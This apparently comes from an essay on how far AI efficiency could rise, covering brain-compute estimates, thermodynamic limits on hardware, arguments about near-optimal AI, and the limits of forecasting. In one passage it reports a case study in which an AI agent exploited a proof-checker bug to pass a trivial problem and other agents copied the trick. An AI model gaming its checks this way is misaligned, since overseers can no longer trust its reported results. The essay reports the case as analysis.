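Davidson and Houlden's figures, which range from 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, describe how much more a system could learn with the same training compute, not how much less compute could produce the same system.

Suppose software improves by ten orders of magnitude and a company still uses 10²⁸ FLOP for training. It gets a system that would have taken 10³⁸ FLOP with the old software. If the same gain could instead reduce training compute, the company could train the original AI researcher with 10¹⁸ FLOP rather than 10²⁸. An Nvidia H100 could do that in 17 minutes at its peak rate. With a gain of 16 orders of magnitude, training would take only 10¹² FLOP, enough for a model with 100 billion active parameters to read five tokens. A model could not learn AI research from five tokens unless most of the knowledge were already built in.

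There must be a minimum amount of compute needed for a fixed ability, and it probably lies much closer than 16 orders of magnitude away. Progress beyond the brain would mostly mean greater ability. The estimate measures compute, so it doesn't show how useful that ability would be. Ten orders of magnitude of effective compute would achieve less than expected if each further order brought a smaller improvement than it has so far.

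Davidson and Houlden themselves raise another objection, based on history. They cite Epoch AI's finding that the training compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by two orders of magnitude in three years, and they note that Epoch AI found no examples of much bigger gains over any period. That is far less than six orders of magnitude, let alone sixteen. But Epoch AI measured reductions in the compute needed for a fixed level of ability, which have a closer limit than gains in what a fixed amount of compute can achieve. Its finding is therefore only weak evidence against large gains of the second kind. Davidson and Houlden also reply that some of the seven factors might exceed their upper guesses, which is true but not evidence that they do.

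### How much computation a brain uses to think

The estimate so far covers efficiency in learning. Efficiency in answering requires a separate comparison with the brain, because wasteful training can still produce a system that answers efficiently.

The usual starting point is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). After consulting more than 30 experts, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He considered 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He relied mainly on estimates of the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms well enough to reproduce its abilities. These figures are not minimums, because the most efficient way to do a task may be very different from the brain's.

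If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, one second of its activity takes as much compute as generating 5,000 tokens with a model that has 100 billion active parameters. A person who spends ten minutes on a competition problem then uses 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, while a 10,000-token answer from the model takes 2 × 10¹⁵, or 300 times less. This overstates the compute the person spends on the problem, because it includes the parts of the brain busy with sight, balance and breathing. Still, it suggests that a model's long chain of reasoning doesn't use excessive compute by human standards.

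The Navier–Stokes run allows the same comparison for research. If the model has 100 billion active parameters, generating the 130 billion output tokens that OpenAI reported took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would take about 300 days to do that much computation. But OpenAI hasn't published the model's size, and the estimate of the brain's speed is uncertain by a factor of 100 in each direction. The table shows how long a brain would take under different assumptions.

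| Active parameters | Brain at 10¹³ FLOP/s | Brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Brain at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 16 years | 60 days | 14 hours |
| 100 billion | 82 years | 300 days | 3 days |
| 1 trillion | 820 years | 8 years | 30 days |

These figures count only the tokens the agents wrote. If the agents also read ten times as many tokens, at the same computation per token, the middle figure would rise from 300 days to about nine years. Attention over long texts would raise it further.

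Taken at face value, 300 days is about 7,200 hours, or three and a half years of full-time work for one mathematician. Mathematicians had spent far longer than that on the problem without solving it. But the agents could draw on everything those mathematicians had published, so the run shows only how much computation the final part of the work took. The estimates range from 14 hours to 820 years before counting reading, so the comparison can't show whether models or people use less computation for research, though it gives no sign that models use millions of times more.

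### The energy limit on hardware

Physics sets a limit on efficiency of hardware that is easier to calculate. When a computer erases a bit, two possible states of its memory become one. The laws of physics don't allow the difference to vanish, so it has to pass into the surroundings as heat. *Landauer's principle* gives the least heat this can produce:

$$E_{\min}=k_BT\ln 2\approx 2.9\times10^{-21}\text{ joules}$$

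Here *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and *T* is the temperature, taken as 300 kelvin (about room temperature). One joule is therefore enough to erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits.

To convert this into FLOP, Forethought assumes that an operation on two 8-bit numbers keeps only an 8-bit result, which erases 8 bits. Intermediate steps erase a few more, so Forethought rounds to 10 erasures per FLOP. The limit is then 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Forethought estimates that chips in early 2025 performed about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, so the limit allows a 3-million-fold improvement, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. It cites an Epoch AI estimate that current chip technology can achieve about a 200-fold improvement.

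Cooling the computer doesn't save much energy on Earth. Erasing a bit produces less heat at a lower temperature, but a refrigerator uses energy to move that heat into warmer surroundings, and at best the two effects cancel.

Ten erasures per FLOP is optimistic for an ordinary circuit. Multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers takes a few hundred logic gates, and a typical gate takes in two bits and puts out one. If the circuit lost 300 bits per FLOP, the limit would fall to 10¹⁸ FLOP per joule. A circuit could come close to ten erasures only if most of its internal steps lost no information.

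Real systems also run well below a chip's peak efficiency. In the test of Qwen3-1.7B with sixteen users, the B300 used 347 millijoules per token. Counting only the operations that use the weights, that is about 10¹⁰ FLOP per joule, a thousand times below Forethought's figure for today's chips. Much of the most immediate improvement could therefore come from moving less data and keeping chips busy, rather than from approaching the limits of physics.

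Forethought adds the orders of magnitude for hardware and software to get about 18. It also counts another 5 for building more chips with energy captured on Earth, and 9 more for capturing all the energy of the Sun. Those last 14 would provide more computation but wouldn't make it more efficient.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. A computer that adds 3 and 5 and keeps only the 8 loses the original numbers, but if it also keeps the 3, it can recover the 5 by subtraction. A *reversible computer* would use only steps that can be undone in this way. After copying out the answer, it would run the calculation backwards to clear its working memory without erasing anything.

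In principle, a reversible computer could use far less energy per operation than Landauer's limit, because its minimum energy use would depend on how many bits it erased in the end, not on how many steps it took. But it would need extra steps to undo its work, and memory to hold the intermediate results. The engineer Jacob Cannell adds in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that reversible circuits are slower, larger and more sensitive to noise, and that engineers haven't worked out how to keep their parts synchronized. Forethought leaves reversible computing out of its total and notes only that the ceiling could be higher if it proves possible.

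### Whether the brain is already near its physical limits

Yudkowsky has claimed that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows, because each nerve signal requires the cell to pump thousands of ions back across its membrane. He took this as a sign that evolution left a lot of room for improvement, and expected the brain's software to be less than 1% efficient too.

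Cannell disagrees. In *Brain Efficiency*, he argues that the brain's energy use is within about an order of magnitude of the limit for a conventional computer of its size. His calculation has three main steps:

- **Reliable bits.** Landauer's minimum, about 0.02 electronvolts per bit, is too little for a reliable switch. At 0.1 electronvolts a switch still fails 1% of the time, and a dependable one needs about 1, or 50 times the minimum.
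- **Wires.** A signal in an ordinary wire loses about that much energy for every nanometre it travels. The brain has so much wiring that its signals need at least 0.1 to 1 watt.
- **Synapses.** Each synapse does something like a multiplication with continuous quantities. Reaching 8-bit precision this way takes about 100,000 charged particles, which adds another 0.1 to 1 watt across the brain.

The brain runs on about 10 watts, so on these figures it uses 5 to 50 times the minimum. The same method roughly predicts the energy that wires use in real chips, which gives the estimate for wires some independent support. Cannell also argues that the brain is slow because speed takes energy. A brain-like computer running a million times faster would need about 10 megawatts.

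If he is right, conventional chips that match the brain's energy efficiency will have little room left to improve. He also doubts that a radically better software design remains to be found, because evolution arrived at similar brains in primates, whales and elephants, and engineers then arrived at neural networks.

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil disputes each step of Cannell's energy calculation. A reliable bit takes more energy to store, but a computer can in principle recover all but the Landauer minimum. A machine also doesn't have to multiply with continuous quantities. DaemonicSigil puts the minimum for a digital 8-bit multiplication at under 0.32 electronvolts, compared with the 6,000 that Cannell's method implies. Moving information has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without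 using energy. Superconducting wires, which lose no energy to resistance, already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional, irreversible computers and agreed that he should always say so, which settles much of the dispute. DaemonicSigil is right that thermodynamics allows machines far more efficient than the brain, but Cannell's case is stronger for chips that engineers know how to build. Combining his 50-fold allowance for reliability with 300 lost bits per multiplication gives a limit of about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per joule. This is 2,000 times Forethought's figure for today's chips, rather than 3 million times.

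A brain with perfectly efficient hardware could still run inefficient algorithms. Cannell's evidence about the brain's algorithms comes mostly from vision. People recognise an object within a second, which leaves time for at most about a hundred steps in sequence, so the brain may be close to the limit on vision. As one critic pointed out, this doesn't show that the brain reasons efficiently. Cannell accepts that it is probably inefficient at newer tasks such as multiplying large numbers. A person who multiplies two 20-digit numbers on paper works out 400 products of digits. At two seconds each, that takes about 13 minutes, or 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by Carlsmith's figure. A chip can do the same calculation in under a thousand operations, so the brain is some fifteen orders of magnitude from the limit on this task.

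Cannell's argument also does not rule out most of the gains that Davidson and Houlden expect. He concludes that the brain is about as efficient as a conventional learning machine can be with 10 watts and a lifetime's experience. But three of their seven factors involve giving the learner more or better data than a lifetime provides. Those gains would remain possible even if evolution had built the best brain that physics allows, and they account for about 2 of the 4 orders of magnitude at the low end and 8.5 of the 14 at the high end.

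## The argument that AI in the far future will be near-optimal

However large the gap between today's AI and the best possible AI, nobody may ever close it. The argument that AI will eventually come close has four premises:

1. For a given machine, range of tasks and prior information, there is a best attainable result.
2. Today's systems fall short of it by a large factor.
3. People or AI systems will keep improving them while the gains exceed the costs.
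4. They can find the better designs with the time and compute available.

The argument doesn't depend on when AI becomes near-optimal, so an obstacle that delayed progress by a century would barely affect it, though it would invalidate forecasts for the 2030s. Only something that ended progress permanently would defeat the argument.

### Whether a best program exists

A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so if every program has a score, at least one has the highest. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian give the example of a computer with 8 megabytes of memory that plays tournament chess against human grandmasters. The memory has about 67 million bits, so the number of possible programs has about 20 million digits. Most of them can't play legal chess, but at least one would earn the most points on average, though Russell and Subramanian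 don't identify it.

The best program depends on the exact task. In another of their examples, a machine has three methods that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the machine must answer after eight seconds, it should use the seven-second method. But if the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, that method finishes in time only 30% of the time, so it is worth 0.21 on average, compared with 0.25 for the five-second method.

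Prior information matters just as much. For a single lock with a 128-bit key, the best program is one that happens to contain the key, and nobody could find that program without finding the key. Russell and Subramanian avoid rewarding such luck by averaging a program's results over all the situations it might face, weighted by probability. If every key is equally likely, a program that contains one key opens only one lock in 2¹²⁸.

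The premise also assumes that a single number can rank the programs. If one program is faster and another more accurate, and nobody has decided how many seconds a mistake is worth, there may be several good programs and no best one. With a fixed scoring rule, a finite machine and stated probabilities, the premise is a mathematical fact. (Blum's problems without a fastest program are no exception, because they need inputs of unlimited size.)

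### How much room is left

There is good evidence that AI still has some room to become more efficient. On questions they could already answer, the reasoning models tested in 2025 wrote roughly two to ten times more tokens than they needed. Training has a longer record of efficiency gains. According to Genewein and colleagues, the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, has fallen about threefold a year, a rate that compounds to a factor of about 59,000 over a decade. They attribute most of the progress to many small changes that add up, and much less to a few breakthroughs.

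They also calculate that if better hardware and software together kept cutting the compute cost of a fixed workload fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

Software gains on a fixed task can't continue at threefold a year for long, because every task requires some minimum amount of computation. If a system uses 100 times that minimum, gains at this rate would reach it in just over four years. So either today's systems use far more than 100 times the minimum, or progress on the task will soon slow.

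The conclusion doesn't depend on a large gap between today's systems and optimal ones, though, because systems with almost no room to improve would already be near-optimal. A larger gap makes the conclusion more important, but it also makes near-optimality harder to reach, because people have to find more improvements. The estimates of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude rest mostly on guesses, so nobody knows how large the gap is.

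### Whether the effort will continue

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *technological maturity* for a state in which a civilisation has nearly the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that it could feasibly achieve. He conjectures that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could give them.

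A civilisation can have a capability without using it efficiently. It might be able to solve every solvable problem and still use 100 times more computation than necessary on some of them. Near-maximal productivity would rule out that much waste in activities that use a lot of resources, but not in those that use few.

Competition gives developers a more immediate reason to keep improving efficiency. Genewein and colleagues describe "military–economic adaptationism", in which those who adopt technologies that increase their productivity or power tend to survive and expand, while those who resist tend to lose influence or disappear. This mechanism favours efficient AI whether or not it is good for people. But competition only rewards being better than one's rivals. If every company's system uses ten times the minimum computation, no company is at a disadvantage until a rival builds a more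 efficient one.

The usual reply is that people stop making improvements when the next one would cost more than it would save. Suppose users spend ten times the minimum on some kind of task, each research project halves the excess, and the savings last five years.

| Users' yearly spending | Cost of research projects | Where research stops |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion each | 1.04 times the minimum |
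| $100 billion | $1 billion for the first, then ten times more each time | 3.25 times the minimum |
| $10 million | $1 billion each | 10 times the minimum, since no project pays |

In the second row, the first two projects save $45 billion and $22.5 billion a year. The third would save $56 billion over five years but cost $100 billion. Whether another project is worth its cost therefore depends on how quickly research costs rise and how much people use AI for the task. A rare task can still benefit from research on common ones if the improvements carry over.

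Keeping an improvement also takes work. Sunehag gives the example of a component that saves one unit of work at stages 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and none in between. After 1,000 stages it has saved ten units. If storing and maintaining it takes 0.02 units per stage, that adds up to 20 units, so an agent minimising its total work would have done better without it. Without the component, the agent would look wasteful on any task where it would have helped.

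Switching to a better design can also take more work than it saves, because other software may rely on the old system's exact responses. In one of Sunehag's constructions, the replacement has to reproduce an incompressible table of responses, so the work of switching grows with the size of the table, while keeping the old system takes a small fixed amount of work. People could therefore know about a better design and still have good reason not to use it. Newcomers with no old system to replace wouldn't have this problem.

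These costs are consistent with the premise that improvement will continue as long as it is profitable. But they weaken the conclusion that AI will be near-optimal, because the process leads to the lowest total cost, including research, upkeep and switching. A system with the lowest total cost might still use several times the minimum computation.

People may also stop for other reasons. Genewein and colleagues discuss how people might deliberately slow AI development after accidents or a public backlash, through licensing, temporary moratoria or caps on capability. They add that economic and military rivalry might override such measures. A temporary pause would only delay near-optimal AI, whereas a permanent worldwide ban or a catastrophe that ended research could prevent it.

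### Rising research effort and AI researchers

Research tends to get harder as a field matures. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. According to Genewein and colleagues, Bloom's team estimated that sustaining this doubling takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. The team also found similar declines in research productivity across a range of industries, products and firms.

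The main reason for hope is that AI systems could do the research. Training a human researcher takes years, but a company could run 20 times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours by taking compute from other work, or within weeks by installing more chips. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, the same money would pay for 18 times as many copies after a little more than a year.

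The research effort needed for each improvement would not be much of an obstacle if it kept rising at the historical rate. If transistor counts doubled every two years for four decades, each doubling took about 15% more researchers than the one before. At that rate, a millionfold increase in research effort would support more than 90 further doublings, which would give a chip far more transistors than it has atoms. But the rate comes from a technology that was far from its limits. Closer to a limit, fewer improvements remain, and each may take much more effort to find.

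Doubling the number of AI researchers also doesn't double their output. OpenAI tested groups of agents of different sizes on a benchmark called SEC-Bench Pro. Sunehag cites an analysis of the results by Toby Ord, who estimated that four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same score, and sixteen about four times as many. If all the agents work at the same speed, sixteen of them finish in a quarter of the time, not a sixteenth. Researchers also have to wait for experiments and for factories to make new chips, however fast they think.

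Progress can speed up even when each improvement takes more compute. Suppose one improvement takes 10,000 hours of human work and 10²⁰ FLOP, and the next takes 1,000 hours and 10²² FLOP. If human work is the bottleneck, the second improvement arrives ten times sooner, although it uses 100 times as much compute. Sunehag therefore proposes a stricter test for self-improving AI. Each system must help to build the next, and the next must be better at improving AI, either by needing less work for a similar gain or by gaining more from the same resources.

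Savings of the first kind can't go on forever. If an improvement takes *w* steps to find, at most *w* − 1 successors in a row can each find a comparable one in fewer steps than the one before. That limit may be very distant, but it means that self-improvement can continue forever only if the goals keep getting more ambitious.

### Finding the best design and recognising it

For a fixed list of tasks with checkable answers, Sunehag's method is certain to find the best routine up to a given length. It alternates each candidate routine's steps with those of a slow search through every possible answer, so every test ends even if the candidate would run forever. It then keeps the candidate with the lowest total work.

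Like universal search, this soon becomes impractical because the number of candidates doubles with each extra bit. The winning candidate may also save no work on tasks outside the list.

Researchers usually start from a design that works and change it, guided by theory and experience. This is far faster than testing every program, but it can get stuck. Genewein and colleagues explain that the assumptions built into a design help it learn from less data at first but may later limit its performance in a way that more compute can't fix. Researchers then need a different kind of design. By the far future they would have had a very long time to look for one, but nobody has shown that a series of discoverable improvements leads from today's systems to the optimum.

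It is also hard to tell how close a system is to optimal. Russell and Subramanian could prove that certain programs were optimal for simple machines, such as a mail sorter that has to read each address before the next letter arrives, because the program only had to choose among a fixed set of methods. Proving that a chess program plays perfectly would take an exhaustive search of the game, which is too large for any computer, so a superintelligence might play perfect chess without anyone being able to prove it.

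Genewein and colleagues add that for some problems, the only way to learn how good an approximate solution can be is to find the approximations and run them. A system could therefore be within a factor of two of the optimum without its developers knowing. The developers might stop improving it too early or keep searching for gains that don't exist.

Developers can make progress without knowing the optimum, as long as they can tell which of two systems is better. This requires a reliable test, and an unreliable one gets more misleading as systems become more efficient. Sunehag shows that if passing a test takes less work than both passing it and doing the real task correctly, every run that passes with the least work gets the real task wrong. For example, a short program could pass a software test by storing the tested answers and return nonsense for all other inputs.

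Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, though some objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott. Pressure to solve more problems with less work could therefore lead AI to become near-optimal at cheating.

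This is one of seven obstacles that Genewein and colleagues list on the way from human-level AI to superintelligence. They leave open how important each one is. The last column is only about whether the obstacle could stop progress permanently.

| Obstacle | What might overcome it | Could it stop progress for good? |
|---|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | Simulations, data generated by AI, more efficient learning | Only where the missing facts can't be observed |
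| Money, energy or materials run short | Income from AI, greater efficiency | It could stop growth in compute, but efficiency would then be worth more |
| Neural networks turn out to be insufficient | New kinds of design | Only if nobody can find a better design |
| Research gets harder | AI researchers | Possibly, close to the limit |
| AI trained on human concepts can't form new ones | Large groups of AI systems, learning from experiments | Probably not, but progress might slow to the speed of experiments |
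| Tests can't measure superhuman ability | Tests built by AI, human judges helped by AI | Possibly, for tasks without a reliable check |
| Deliberate slowdown | Economic and military competition | Only if it is worldwide and permanent |

The obstacle about new concepts is a hypothesis by Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, that computation can't discover basic new concepts by itself because only a being with experiences can connect symbols to physical reality. As an illustration, Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model would reach general relativity without calculus or the concept of universal gravitation, though this is an intuition, not a result. People also started without those concepts, but on Lerchner's view they could form them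 because they have experiences.

### Three meanings of "near-optimal"

"Near-optimal" might mean that no human can find an improvement, which Eliezer Yudkowsky calls *efficiency*. An agent is efficient relative to people if they can't predict a systematic error in its estimates or think of a better plan than the one it chose. The strongest chess engines already meet this standard, because a person who prefers a different move is almost always wrong. A later engine may still beat today's strongest engines, so an agent can be efficient and still be far from optimal.

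AI will be efficient in Yudkowsky's sense if research continues until AI is clearly better than people. This doesn't require an optimum to exist, or anyone to find a design close to one. Genewein and colleagues consider a similar definition of superintelligence, under which help from a large group of humans makes little difference to a system's performance. If AI research continues, efficiency in Yudkowsky's sense is the best supported version of the conclusion, at least for tasks where developers can measure success.

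A stronger claim is that AI will come within a factor of ten of the optimum on common tasks. For this to happen, an optimum must exist, research must remain worthwhile and the better designs must be discoverable. The first two conditions are likely to hold for tasks on which people spend billions of dollars. Discovering the better designs is plausible for programming, mathematics and logistics, where a computer can check many answers, but less certain for tasks such as writing or giving advice.

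Even for simple tasks, the factor depends on how the task is defined. A model with 100 billion active parameters that calls a calculator to multiply two 20-digit numbers uses over ten billion times as many operations as the multiplication itself. But if the task is to answer a question in ordinary English, the system also has to understand the question, and nobody knows the minimum computation needed for that. The claim about common tasks is therefore plausible for the far future, but in most cases nobody can currently check it.

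The strongest version of the claim is that AI will be near-optimal on every task. This is impossible if the standard is the best program for each separate task. The best program for a single yes-or-no question just prints the stored answer. A gigabyte of memory can hold about eight billion such answers, so no program limited to a gigabyte can match those single-question programs on ten billion unrelated questions.

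Sunehag also proves that very deep tasks exist for a whole family of systems, not just for one. A single test, fixed in advance, can have levels that eventually require more work from each system in the family than any chosen budget allows.

A weaker standard would compare a system with the best single program for all the tasks together. Meeting this standard is possible, but the economic argument gives no reason to expect near-optimal performance on rare tasks, where research wouldn't be profitable.

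### Why near-optimal would not mean all-knowing

Even a perfect forecaster would get many things wrong. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in the initial measurements is ε and grows in proportion to *e*<sup>λ*t*</sup>, a forecast stays within a tolerance δ for about

$$T=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}$$

leaving out a constant. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, uses this standard result as one of two basic limits on intelligent systems. The other is Gödel's theorem that no consistent set of axioms capable of arithmetic can prove every truth about it. He also argues that an agent can't in general work out how far ahead it can predict, but he gives only a sketch of a proof.

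If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements 1,000 times more precise extend the forecast by about 20 days, and measurements a million times more precise extend it by about 40. A better program can remove errors caused by a poor model of the atmosphere, but it can't make up for missing measurements.

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence concluded from this kind of uncertainty that there is probably a limit to how intelligent anything can be. Sotala (2016) quotes his argument in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* and accepts that the limits are real, but replies that this doesn't show that humans are anywhere near them.

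His main evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, where participants predicted events such as whether Greece would leave the European Union by a certain date. Their Brier scores could range from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2, and always answering 50% gives 0.5. After the first year, the best forecasters scored 0.25 and the other participants 0.37. A year later, the best had reached 0.07. They were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead, and they did better than professional intelligence analysts with access to secret information.

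Most forecasters therefore did much worse than public information allowed. The size of the later improvement is less certain, because the questions changed from year to year and some may have been easier. Even the best possible forecaster can't expect a score of zero when events are uncertain. If an event has a 70% chance given everything anyone could know, the best forecast is 70%, and its expected score is 0.42.

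The results cover only forecasts up to about a year ahead. In Tetlock's earlier study of long-range political forecasts, experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that such long-range forecasting is impossible. They argue that if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would have changed in ways nobody could have worked out. They may be right about forecasts over decades, but we can't tell from the experts' failure alone whether the future was unpredictable or the experts missed the pattern.

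Feedback could help settle this in some fields. Sotala cites a comparison of professions in which weather forecasters and chess masters perform well, while stockbrokers and parole officers perform badly. Weather forecasters face similar tasks every day and soon learn whether they were right. An AI system could learn from the outcomes of millions of parole decisions, far more than any officer sees, and might find patterns that people have missed. If no such patterns exist, even an optimal system would do little better than the officers.
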